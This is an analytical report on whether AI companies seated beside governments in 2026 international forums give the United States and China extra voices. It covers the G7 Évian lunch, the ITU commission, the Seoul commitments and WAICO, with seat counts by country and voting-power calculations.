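# AI companies and their home governments in the same international forums: do the United States and China get a second voice?

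## What double representation means and why it arises with AI

Double representation occurs when a government voices its state's interests in an international body and a participant that counts as separate voices them again. Older organisations that seat private groups alongside governments have also had this problem. It arises again with artificial intelligence because company executives now take part in international AI meetings alongside presidents and prime ministers.

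One such meeting took place in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026, the last day of the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Over a working lunch of more than two hours, the leaders discussed AI with about a dozen technology executives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sat between US President Donald Trump and Egypt's President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. An OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* said Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Trump also addressed the group, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Altman told the leaders "We are an American company" and said American law would govern it, in closed-door remarks published in Axios' *New global order* (2026).

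Whether the United States had one voice or two at that table depends on whose position Altman was presenting and how he came to hold it.

Double representation arises when the others at the table count a company as a participant in its own right, so its agreement with its home government looks like a second opinion. Bringing more officials does not have this effect. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) notes that Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce to the lunch, but everyone in the room knew that the four men spoke for one government.

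### The terms

A mixed forum is an international body or meeting in which companies take part alongside governments. The Évian lunch was a mixed forum that lasted an afternoon. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes others meant to last longer. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026, all 193 member states met with companies, academics and civil society groups. The AI for Good Global Commission, formed the same month, has about 44 members, including chief executives and heads of state.

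A company seat is a recognised place for a company in an international forum, with a right to speak, to draft or to vote. These rights carry very different amounts of influence. The G7 works by consensus among governments, so the executives at Évian could try to persuade them but had no vote.

A company's home state is the state whose law and government have the strongest hold on it, usually the one where it has its headquarters. Altman's remark identifies a home state about as plainly as a company is likely to. Google DeepMind is harder to place. It is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014, and American law and politics reach it through its parent, so the United States is the better answer. The National's coverage before the lunch fits that reading and already treated company seats as national ones. Its article *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that all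 the G7 countries were "to be represented" among the executives, and for the United Kingdom it named the head of Synthesia, a much smaller British company.

Some companies are also national champions, meaning that their home state supports them and expects them to serve national aims, whether they are state-owned or private. Being based in a country is not enough to make a company its national champion. A government can fall out with a company it might otherwise have favoured, as the Trump administration did in 2026 with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

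### Why governments invite AI companies

Governments invite these companies because the companies have things governments need and lack. *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026), an essay on the Évian guest list, describes a G7 "increasingly organized around power it does not formally hold". Behram groups the AI executives with another guest, the United Arab Emirates, which brought oil and capital, and points out that the G7 until recently treated such companies as something to regulate.

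Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. Company managers therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Companies also hold most of the computing power in AI supercomputers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that their share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

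AI companies also have knowledge that governments lack. The UN panel observes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up. On the eve of the lunch, Kirton (2026) wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that Mythos, an Anthropic model that exposed weaknesses in their countries' cybersecurity, had shocked them all. By Kirton's count, the lunch was only the second time in the G7's 52 years that leaders had met business representatives in a formal session of the summit, after a session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

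This lack of knowledge explains the invitations, but it also makes double representation more serious. A prime minister who cannot check what an executive tells her will look for other signs that it is true, such as the American president's agreement. If the two agree for reasons other than the merits of the claim, their agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks.

If forums issue invitations according to importance in AI, their lists will lean heavily towards the United States and China. The UN panel puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models and those in China produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world.

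The computing shares deserve some caution. The panel took them from Pilz and colleagues, whose data run only to March 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. The shares also reflect where the machines are, and a customer in Nairobi can rent a machine in Virginia. Ownership is probably a more useful measure for a question about company seats. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the United States also leads by ownership. Chinese ownership is less clear. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers companies based in the country, does not imply that the Chinese government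 owns the chips, and excludes smuggled chips.

The G7 has no Chinese member, so its Évian summit could illustrate only the American half of the problem. France was also doubly represented there, on a smaller scale, with both its president and the head of Mistral, a French AI company, at the table. Many other countries lacked even one voice in AI governance. The UN panel cites a 2025 finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took no part in the major discussions on the subject.

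### Three routes to the same position

An aligned seat is a company seat whose holder takes the home government's position, for whatever reason. The holder's reason for doing so determines who gains.

Direction is alignment that comes from a government's instruction, threat or reward. The government may tell the company what to say, or the company may know what it stands to lose by contradicting the government. In the second case, there may be no instruction for an outsider to find. Direction gives the state two voices in the full sense, because the state can change what the company says by changing its own position.

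Convergence is alignment that comes from shared interests rather than instruction. A company that sells worldwide would rather satisfy one regulator than eight, and its home government wants to write the rules. Before Évian, Kirton saw something similar in the United States, where the interests of the government and its companies were "converging", partly because neither wanted fifty states to write fifty sets of AI rules. The state still benefits when a company repeats its position out of self-interest, but it cannot rely on the company once their interests diverge.

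The company may also have shaped the government's position beforehand, by lobbying or because officials had nobody else to ask. The government then presents the company's view in the forum, and the company repeats it. The company therefore has two voices and the state may have none of its own, though an observer would think the state had two. Removing the company's seat would not solve this, because the company would still speak through its government.

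CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, offers a framework that covers all three. It sorts jurisdictions by how much control the state has over AI and how concentrated private power is in a few firms. Where the state is strong and firms have little power, firms either become instruments of state policy or collude with the state to form "a single nexus of power". Where a few firms are powerful, the state can monitor them more easily because there are fewer of them, but it is more exposed to capture. CERRE places China among the states that subordinate their firms and judges that US federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model since 2025. Subordination corresponds to direction, and capture to the case where the company held the position first. Collusion is harder to classify. It may be convergence, but it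 is direction if the government pays for the agreement.

The routes look alike to someone observing a single meeting. At Évian, the Trump administration and several American executives favoured global standards under American leadership. Semafor credits Altman with suggesting a forum to set them, which might indicate that OpenAI was leading, but a company can also suggest an idea it knows its government will like.

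A better test of why a company and its government agree is to watch what happens when one of them changes position. If the government reverses itself and the company follows against its own commercial interest, the government was directing the company. If the company stays where it was and the two now disagree, their positions had merely converged. If the company moves first and the government follows, the company had probably been shaping policy. The test requires a reversal, which observers cannot arrange, and real cases will often be mixtures.

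### Three senses of independence

A company accused of being its government's second voice will usually reply that it is independent. That can mean three things:

- **Free appointment:** the government did not choose the delegate.
- **Freedom from compulsion:** the government cannot force the company.
- **Independent conduct:** the company does in fact dissent.

A company can have one of these without the others, as Anthropic's position at Évian shows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had free appointment as far as Washington was concerned, because France, as host, issued the invitations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that he was on a list that the French presidency released. But Anthropic did not have freedom from compulsion. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported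 for the Associated Press that five days before the lunch the US government barred all non-Americans from using the company's most advanced models, and Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify. Amodei had quarrelled with Trump in public for months, but he proposed at the lunch that Washington lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. He may have feared further orders, or he may have sincerely believed that American leadership is best. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want it.

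Free appointment is the easiest of the three to write into a rule and to check, but it protects against the least, because a government that can threaten a company does not need to pick the company's delegate. Freedom from compulsion comes in degrees, and it is doubtful that any large company is completely free from compulsion by its home state. Outsiders can observe independent conduct, but a company that never dissents may simply agree with its government, and one that fights its government over military contracts may still follow it on technical standards.

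### Expertise or extra votes

People who favour company seats argue that companies bring expertise and an interest distinct from that of any government. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives' proposal at Évian "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the resulting standards are binding. On this account, the companies wanted one homogeneous world market, an aim that no single government has to share. Kirton also expected the executives to be useful because they could tell Trump that the United States cannot keep its own networks safe or stay ahead of China without its G7 partners. By saying this to him in front of his allies, they would add something that the US government would not have said.

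Critics reply that the seats mostly give more votes, or equivalent influence, to the states that are already strongest. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told POLITICO after the lunch that American firms tend to ask for trust while they set standards at home and export them, and that "owning the standards" is the way to become unassailable abroad. Mensch competes with those firms, which is a reason to discount his warning somewhat, but not to ignore it. McNeil (2026) makes a related argument in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the United Nations risks entrenching the dominant AI companies because it hopes to spread AI with their money, computing power and expertise. McNeil worries more about corporate power than American power, and that worry applies to a company that speaks through its government.

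The Évian summit was a small test of Kirton's hope. The US government had just cut off its own allies from an American company's models, and that company's head was in the room. According to Mensch, the lunch discussion did not address the suspension "head-on" but approached it through the interdependence of supply chains. One attendee's account of one lunch cannot settle the question. Both camps can agree that the executives know more about AI than the ministers do, but they disagree about how often a company will tell other governments something its own government would prefer them not to hear.

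## Who sits at the table: counting seats by country

The fullest list of company and government seats is for the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched in July 2026. The African news site ITEdgeNews published the names and posts of its 44 founding members. Of these, 27 come from companies, eight from governments, six from intergovernmental bodies such as UNESCO and the African Union, and three from other organisations.

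| Country (companies by headquarters) | Company members | Government member |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12: Amazon, Anthropic, FedEx, Fusion Fund, FYI.AI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Salesforce, Social Capital | No |
| France | 2: Bel Group, Orange | No |
| India | 2: Bharti Enterprises, Reliance Industries | No |
| Switzerland | 2: Adecco, Roche | No |
| United Kingdom | 2: London Stock Exchange Group, Vodafone | No |
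| China | 1: ZTE | No |
| Canada | 1: Cohere | No |
| Ireland | 1: Accenture | No |
| Japan | 1: Sakana AI | No |
| Luxembourg | 1: ArcelorMittal | No |
| South Africa | 1: MTN | No |
| Singapore | 1: Grab | Yes |
| Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo | None | Yes |

Only Singapore has both a government member and a company member: its digital minister and the head of Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. The United States has twelve company seats and China has one, but neither government has a member. The two governments may have declined to join, or nobody may have asked them.

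Some of these entries are open to argument. Accenture, a consulting firm, has its headquarters in Dublin, but its shares trade in New York and its chief executive is American, so it could count as a thirteenth American company. Fusion Fund and Social Capital could be left out because they are venture capital funds, which only invest in other companies. The GSMA, one of the three "other" organisations, is the mobile phone industry's trade association and could reasonably count as a company voice. Depending on these choices, American companies hold between 38% and 48% of the company seats, while China has one seat in every case.

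Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* named Saudi Arabia among the countries with policymakers on the commission, but no Saudi official appears among the 44 commissioners. ITU expects more commissioners to join, so a Saudi official may still be added.

The count also depends on whether members are classed by office or by nationality. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) credits Africa with eight members. Six of them hold African posts: four in governments, one at the African Union and one at MTN, a South African mobile operator. The other two are the heads of the World Trade Organization and UNESCO, who are Nigerian and Egyptian. Counting by nationality would also give the United States another seat, because the ITU's secretary-general, who is the commission's vice-chair, is American. Nationality is a poor way to count international officials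 because, unlike company executives, they undertake not to take instructions from any government.

Many of the 27 are not AI companies in any ordinary sense. Bel, for example, makes Babybel cheese, and ArcelorMittal makes steel. Only eight are among the companies best known for AI models or the chips that run them, and six of those are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The other two are Cohere and Sakana AI. ZTE mainly makes telecommunications equipment, and none of China's best-known model developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, has a seat.

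Importance in AI did not decide which companies were invited, at least in China's case. According to the UN scientific panel, Chinese institutions produced about a third of the notable AI models of 2025, yet China has one of the 27 company seats. American institutions produced about 55% of the models and have 44% of the seats.

Formally, a seat on the commission carries little power. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes a body that will "help identify practical pathways" to trustworthy AI, and mentions neither votes nor binding decisions. The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years and which the overview credits with shaping policy debates and mobilising investment. Members can therefore expect to speak and probably to influence what the commission publishes. Axios doubted that they would agree on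 concrete goals that rise above politics, and thought they had the best chance of doing so on bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people still offline. Telephone companies may be able to contribute more to that work than AI laboratories.

### The Évian lunch

At Évian, every G7 government sat down with at least one company from its own country. Chan named nine companies whose heads were due at the lunch. An earlier, explicitly non-exhaustive list on Euronext omitted Italy's Domyn but included Meta, Salesforce and India's Sarvam AI, which Chan did not name. Together the lists contain 12 companies, but POLITICO reported that 11 chief executives were present. This may be because the Euronext list has Alex Wang representing Meta, and he is not its chief executive, or because someone did not attend.

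By headquarters, four of the twelve companies were American (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce), two were British (Google DeepMind and Synthesia), and Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and India had one each. If Google DeepMind is counted by its owner's country instead, five were American and one was British. On that count, the United States had six principal voices at the lunch, including President Trump, and each of the other G7 countries had two.

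Tanner and colleagues note that France invited the governments of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. Of these countries, only India had a company on either list, so it could also have had two seats. South Korea's absence from the company lists is odd, since it has a large chip industry and its own AI developers.

The seating plan also favoured the Americans. Trump sat between Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Axios reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sat between Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. All four seats beside the two presidents went to heads of American-owned companies, although a French company was also in the room.

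Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, saw the spread of companies as deliberate. On this reading, the other G7 members wanted their own companies there as a counterweight because they did not want to depend on American ones, and Washington's order to suspend Anthropic's models a few days earlier had strengthened that wish. This is a defence of sorts for double representation, since it implies that if the Americans bring companies, every other country should bring one too. But that only helps countries with a company to bring, such as Germany or Japan, and leaves Kenya with one voice among a larger number.

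### Signatures at Seoul and New Delhi

American and Chinese companies were among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most advanced models, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they set.

Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea, which hosted the summit with the United Kingdom, had Naver and Samsung. The United Arab Emirates had G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, although the institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and is hardly a company. Canada had Cohere, France had Mistral and China had Zhipu. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China signed later, which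 raised the totals to 11 American and three Chinese signatories out of 20.

Governments signed separate documents. The United States joined the leaders' Seoul Declaration, while China signed neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement the next day. Zhipu's promises at the summit can therefore hardly have repeated a position Beijing took there, though Beijing may still have been content to see a Chinese company on the list.

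Signing is a weak way for a country to gain a second voice. Each company made a promise about its own conduct, so the nine American signatures did not outvote anyone. But a long list of American names can make the text look like the industry's settled view, which then becomes the starting point for the next negotiation.

Companies made lighter promises at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, agreeing to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Several Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, signed alongside American ones. Host countries seem to favour their own companies, as two South Korean companies also signed at Seoul and France's Mistral had a seat at Évian.

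### Forums built around governments

In the UN Global Dialogue, by contrast, each member state has a place by right, and companies attend as one group among several. There is no fixed list of company members, so the number from each country depends on which companies attend. This favours companies that can afford a permanent staff for such meetings.

Tanner and colleagues report that the American government took part there only at working level, through a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth.

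Before the meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some evidence that seats for non-governments bring in different priorities. It is weak evidence about the United States, however, because the ranking pools 193 governments, most of them from developing countries with obvious reasons to care about capacity. An American company that put safety first could still have agreed with its own government.

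China has gone furthest in reserving seats for states. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Kazakh and Togolese ministers on the ITU's commission both signed for their countries, the Togolese minister two weeks after the ceremony.

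She was part of a second group, from eight more states, that signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The figures add up if the original 29 did not include China.

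Companies appear to have no seat in WAICO. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises the founding agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, which excludes companies such as Huawei and Microsoft. It may also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. Company experts could take part in these or join a national delegation, but in a delegation they would openly speak for their government.

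The table below collects the counts. "Government" means a government's own place in the same forum or, for Seoul, its signature on the leaders' declaration.

| Forum | What a company can do | United States | China | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Évian lunch, June 2026 | Speak; no vote | Government and 4 companies (5 by ownership) | Neither | 12 on the combined lists |
| AI for Good Global Commission, July 2026 | Speak and probably help draft; no binding vote | 12 companies (13 with Accenture), no government | 1 company, no government | 27 |
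| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sign promises about its own conduct | Government and 9 companies, later 11 | 1 company, later 3; no government | 16, later 20 |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Speak | Government; number of companies not fixed | Government; number of companies not fixed | Not fixed |
| WAICO, founded July 2026 | No seat | Neither | Government only | 0 |

The table omits New Delhi because the companies that signed there, as in Seoul, committed only themselves.

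### What makes a company American or Chinese

All these figures assume that each company has one nationality, which is doubtful for some companies. Under international law, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), when it rejected Belgium's claim against Spain on behalf of Belgians who held most of the shares in a power company registered in Canada.

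That rule settles which government may bring a claim for a company, but it is much less useful for finding out whose interests the company will voice. Grab, for example, began in Malaysia and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Its parent is legally a Cayman Islands company, its shares trade in New York, and Uber is among its large shareholders. Under the court's rule, Grab would count as speaking for the Cayman Islands, which is absurd. Singapore is the only country with both a government and a company on the ITU's commission, so the one exact case of doubling there depends on counting Grab by its head office. Singapore is still the best answer if the test is which government has the strongest hold on the company, since Grab's managers work there and Singapore's regulators can reach them.

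Counting by ownership gives a clear answer when one owner has control, as with Google DeepMind. The family of Lakshmi Mittal, an Indian citizen, is by far the largest shareholder in ArcelorMittal, so this method would move the company from Luxembourg to India. Luxembourg would then have no company on the commission, and India would have three. Accenture has thousands of shareholders, but the largest are American investment funds, so it would probably move from Ireland to the United States.

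Counting by ownership also adds governments that the first count missed. The French state and its investment bank hold about 23% of the telephone company Orange, so France has a shareholder's influence over one member of the commission even though it has no minister there. In South Africa, a state-owned fund manager is the largest shareholder in MTN. These ties are stronger than merely being based in the same country, although a minority stake does not let a government dictate what a company's chief executive says.

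Foreign investment does not necessarily make a company foreign. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has taken money from Nvidia and American venture funds, and the Dutch company ASML has a large stake in Mistral, but Sakana is still Japanese and Mistral is still French because the investors did not buy control. A foreign investor can still make a company slower to side with its home government, since the company must also answer to the investor.

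The doubtful cases change the totals less than their number suggests. Counting by ownership raises the American total from 12 to 13 on the commission and from four to five at Évian. China's figures stay the same because ZTE is Chinese by registration, headquarters and main shareholder. Doubtful cases would be a bigger problem for anyone writing a rule to limit seats by country. The UN's scientific panel can limit how many members share a nationality because people have passports. A forum that wanted to do the same with companies would have to choose a test of nationality, and borderline companies could then change their paperwork to pass it.

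### When two is the wrong number

"Double representation" suggests that a country is represented by one government and one company. That is true of France, Germany and Japan at Évian and of Singapore on the ITU's commission, but not of the United States or China, the two countries that cause most of the worry.

At Évian the United States had up to six voices. This could be worse than doubling, but only if the companies agreed with their government, and each additional company might dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI are fierce competitors, and an executive who sees a rival repeat the president's line may find a reason to depart from it. A seat count therefore gives only the maximum number of voices a state could have, since the actual number depends on how many of the companies agree with their government.

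Neither the American nor the Chinese government has an official on the commission, so companies cannot give either state a second voice there. The companies may be standing in for their governments, which can then get their views across without committing themselves, or they may speak only for themselves, in which case the two governments have no voice there at all. The minister from Namibia would find it hard to tell which, because there is no American official in the room whose views she could compare with an American executive's.

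Agreement among companies from one country could mislead a participant from another. If the heads of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all tell her that open trade in AI chips and services will help her country, she may count this as three independent opinions. But they answer to the same government and sell to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of the companies were Brazilian. This can happen in any forum with several companies from one state, whether or not that state's government attends.

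The American government is also less represented in forums with wider membership. The president went to the G7, an adviser went to the UN dialogue, and the government has no seat on the ITU's commission, which has more American companies than any other 2026 forum for which there is a list. China's pattern is nearly the reverse. Its government founded WAICO, which has no seats for companies, so a Chinese developer that disagreed with Beijing would have no seat there from which to object. Few Chinese companies take part in the forums that do admit them.

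## What an aligned seat is worth

The value of an aligned seat to its home state depends on how often the seat changes the forum's decision, which can be calculated exactly only when the forum votes. The main AI forums of 2026 give companies no binding vote, but the International Labour Organization has long given one to employers' delegates.

### Voting power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the early European Community. From 1958 Luxembourg had one of the Council's 17 votes, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. They had four, four, four, two and two votes, and any combination of these is even, so Luxembourg had no voting power.

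The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a better measure in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently proposed much the same measure in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). The Penrose–Banzhaf measure defines a member's voting power as the probability that its vote decides the result if every other member votes by tossing a coin. This is the fraction of all the ways the other members could vote in which this member's vote would change the result. Scores range from 0 for a member like Luxembourg, whose vote never changes the result, to 1 for a dictator, whose vote always decides it.

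Penrose started instead from the probability of being on the winning side. Even a powerless member is on that side half the time by luck, so Penrose doubled the probability and subtracted one. This removes the luck and gives the same number as counting decisive votes.

### Ten states and five companies

In a hypothetical body of ten states, each with one vote, a proposal needs six votes to pass. One state's vote decides the result only if exactly five of the other nine vote yes. There are 126 ways to choose those five and 512 ways for the nine states to vote, so each state's power is 126/512, or about 0.246.

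Now the body admits five companies, each with a vote, and the majority becomes 8 of 15. If all fifteen members vote independently, a member decides the outcome only when the other fourteen split seven to seven. That happens in 3,432 of 16,384 cases, so each member has a power of 0.209. Every state has lost about 15% of its power because the body is bigger. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives the general rule that a member's power shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of members.

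Suppose next that one company always votes as its home government does, so the two form a bloc with two votes. The bloc decides the result if six or seven of the other thirteen members vote yes. With fewer yes votes it cannot bring the total to eight, and with more the motion passes without it. That covers 1,716 + 1,716 = 3,432 of the 8,192 ways the thirteen can vote, or 0.419, exactly double the power of a single member. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) shows that a voter who takes over one other voter's vote always ends up with the sum of their two powers.

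If three companies follow the same government, the bloc has four votes and decides whenever four, five, six or seven of the other eleven members vote yes. This happens in 330 + 462 + 462 + 330 = 1,584 of 2,048 cases, or 0.773. Any other member now decides only when the bloc and three of the remaining ten members vote yes, or when the bloc votes no and seven of the ten vote yes. Each can happen in 120 ways, for a total of 240 out of 2,048, or 0.117.

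| Companies that follow the government | Votes in the bloc | Power of the bloc | Power of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.419 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.612 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.773 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.891 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.961 | 0.031 |

With three followers, the government controls 27% of the votes and decides the result 77% of the time. A state with no company decides it 11.7% of the time, down from 24.6% in the original body, even though it still has its vote and nobody has broken a rule.

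The gains shrink as the bloc grows. The first company adds 0.209 and the fifth adds only 0.070, because another member makes less difference to a bloc that already wins most votes. Each company adds the power it had as an independent member just before it joined, and that power falls as the bloc grows. This is also why the bloc's power can't be calculated by multiplying one member's power by the number of members. Six separate members have 0.209 each, which would add up to 1.257, and a probability can't be larger than 1.

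Felsenthal and Machover's 2003 paper also describes a way to put a price on a vote. If a state gains $1 billion when a standard passes and loses $1 billion when it fails, and knows nothing about how the others will vote, then control of one company's vote is worth $209 million to it. A second vote adds $193 million, and a fifth adds $70 million. A government with no followers therefore has the most to gain from acquiring one.

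### What coin-tossing leaves out

The measure assumes that delegates vote at random, which they do not. Felsenthal and Machover acknowledge that actual influence also depends on diplomatic skill, political weight, and what each member wants and how badly. They deliberately leave these factors out to measure how much power the rules alone give each member. The measure is therefore suitable for designing a forum but much less suitable for predicting its next vote.

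Banzhaf's *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) applied the measure to American presidential elections and found that voters in large states had more power than voters in small ones. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-tossing model behind such results against American and European election data and rejected it. The model predicts too many close results in large electorates, so it overstates the power of voters there. This error grows with size, so it should be smaller for a body of fifteen than for an electorate of millions. But part of the criticism still applies, because delegates read the same news and rely on the same allies, so their votes will tend to move together.

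*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) describes a family of models in which all voters share one probability of voting yes. If that probability is always one half, the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the result is the Shapley–Shubik index, the other widely used measure of voting power. Under the second assumption, a single member of the fifteen-member body has a power of 0.067, a government with one follower has 0.143, and a government with three has 0.333.

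All the figures are much lower when members share a mood, because the vote is often too lopsided for any one of them to change. But the bloc's advantage is larger, with four votes worth five times as much as one, compared with 3.7 times under coin-tossing. So 0.773 is not a forecast, but the conclusion that three loyal companies are worth a great deal does not depend on the coin-tossing assumption.

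### Companies that follow some of the time

Real companies will not follow their government on every vote. Suppose that a government has *n* companies in the forum and that each agrees with it with probability *p*. The government's own vote counts as 1. A company that agrees adds 1, and a company that disagrees cancels one vote, so on average each company contributes *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The government's position therefore starts with an expected net

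1 + *n*(2*p* − 1) votes.

If three companies each agree with their government three times out of four, the government has 2.5 net votes on average, including its own. When *p*, the probability that a company agrees with its government, is 0.5, the companies add nothing on average, because each is as likely to cancel the government's vote as to support it. Below 0.5 they reduce the government's net vote, and below one third they outweigh its own vote on average.

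*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) applies a similar model to the United States Senate, with each member of a team following its leader with probability *p*. According to the voting records it cites, Democratic senators voted with their party 94% of the time on average in the 2011–2012 Congress, and Republican senators 84%. A company that sided with its home government 75% of the time would be a looser ally than the average senator of either party.

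The expected number of votes is also a fair guide to power, provided that the companies really are following their government. With three companies at *p* = 0.75 in the fifteen-member body, a government that changed its position would change the result with probability 0.510, close to two and a half times the power of a single member.

Zwillinger's own measure gives a different answer, because he counts a team as powerful when its votes are hard to predict. A team then has the most power when its members ignore their leader completely. This does describe how hard other delegates will try to persuade the team, though it sounds perverse as a measure of power. Delegates have no reason to try to persuade a company that always votes with its government, and would do better to talk to the government.

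### Agreement without control

The last calculation depends on the assumption that companies tend to change their positions when their government changes its own. An outsider who sees only that they agree has no basis for assuming this.

Suppose three companies always vote with their home government because of convergence rather than direction. The government will be on the winning side 89% of the time, just as it would be if it directed their votes. But if it changed its mind, only its own vote would move. That vote decides the result only when the three companies and exactly four of the other eleven members are already on its side, which has a probability of 0.161, compared with 0.773 under direction. The probability is even lower than the 0.209 for a government with no aligned companies, because the companies' votes often help give its side a majority without it.

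A government that merely agrees with its companies is lucky rather than powerful. If all members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, how often a member wins determines how often its vote is decisive. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* notes that this link holds only under those assumptions, known as the Penrose–Banzhaf model. When votes are correlated, a state can win nearly always and have very little control over the outcome. Other states lose just as often in either case, so they may not care about the difference during a vote. They should care when they bargain, because a concession from a government that directs its companies brings four votes, while a concession from one that merely agrees with them brings one.

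Felsenthal and Machover distinguish annexation from alliance. In an annexation, one voter takes over the others' votes and uses them for its own ends. In an alliance, the members agree to vote as one but settle the common position among themselves by some rule. If the government and its three companies formed an alliance that needed three of its four members to support a proposal, each member would sway the bloc's position with probability 0.375, and the bloc would sway the forum with probability 0.773. The government would then sway the forum with probability 0.290, the product of the two. This is better than the 0.209 it would have alone but far below the 0.773 it would have under annexation, and each company would have as much power as the government. If a company has captured its government, the company has annexed the government's vote, and the power belongs to the company.

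A high rate of agreement between a company and its government is weak evidence even that they share interests. If each votes yes on 90% of proposals for unrelated reasons, they will agree 82% of the time. A fairer test would compare how often the company and foreign companies each agree with the company's home government. Even a large gap would not show whether the government directs the company or the two reach the same positions independently.

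### When nobody votes

Most AI meetings that reach decisions do so by consensus. A text passes if nobody objects, so every full participant in effect has a veto.

Vetoes don't add up the way votes do, so a government that already has a veto gains no blocking power from a company that also has one. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) make this point about blocs that contain a member with a veto in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*. That member can block a proposal alone, so its allies add nothing to the bloc's power to block.

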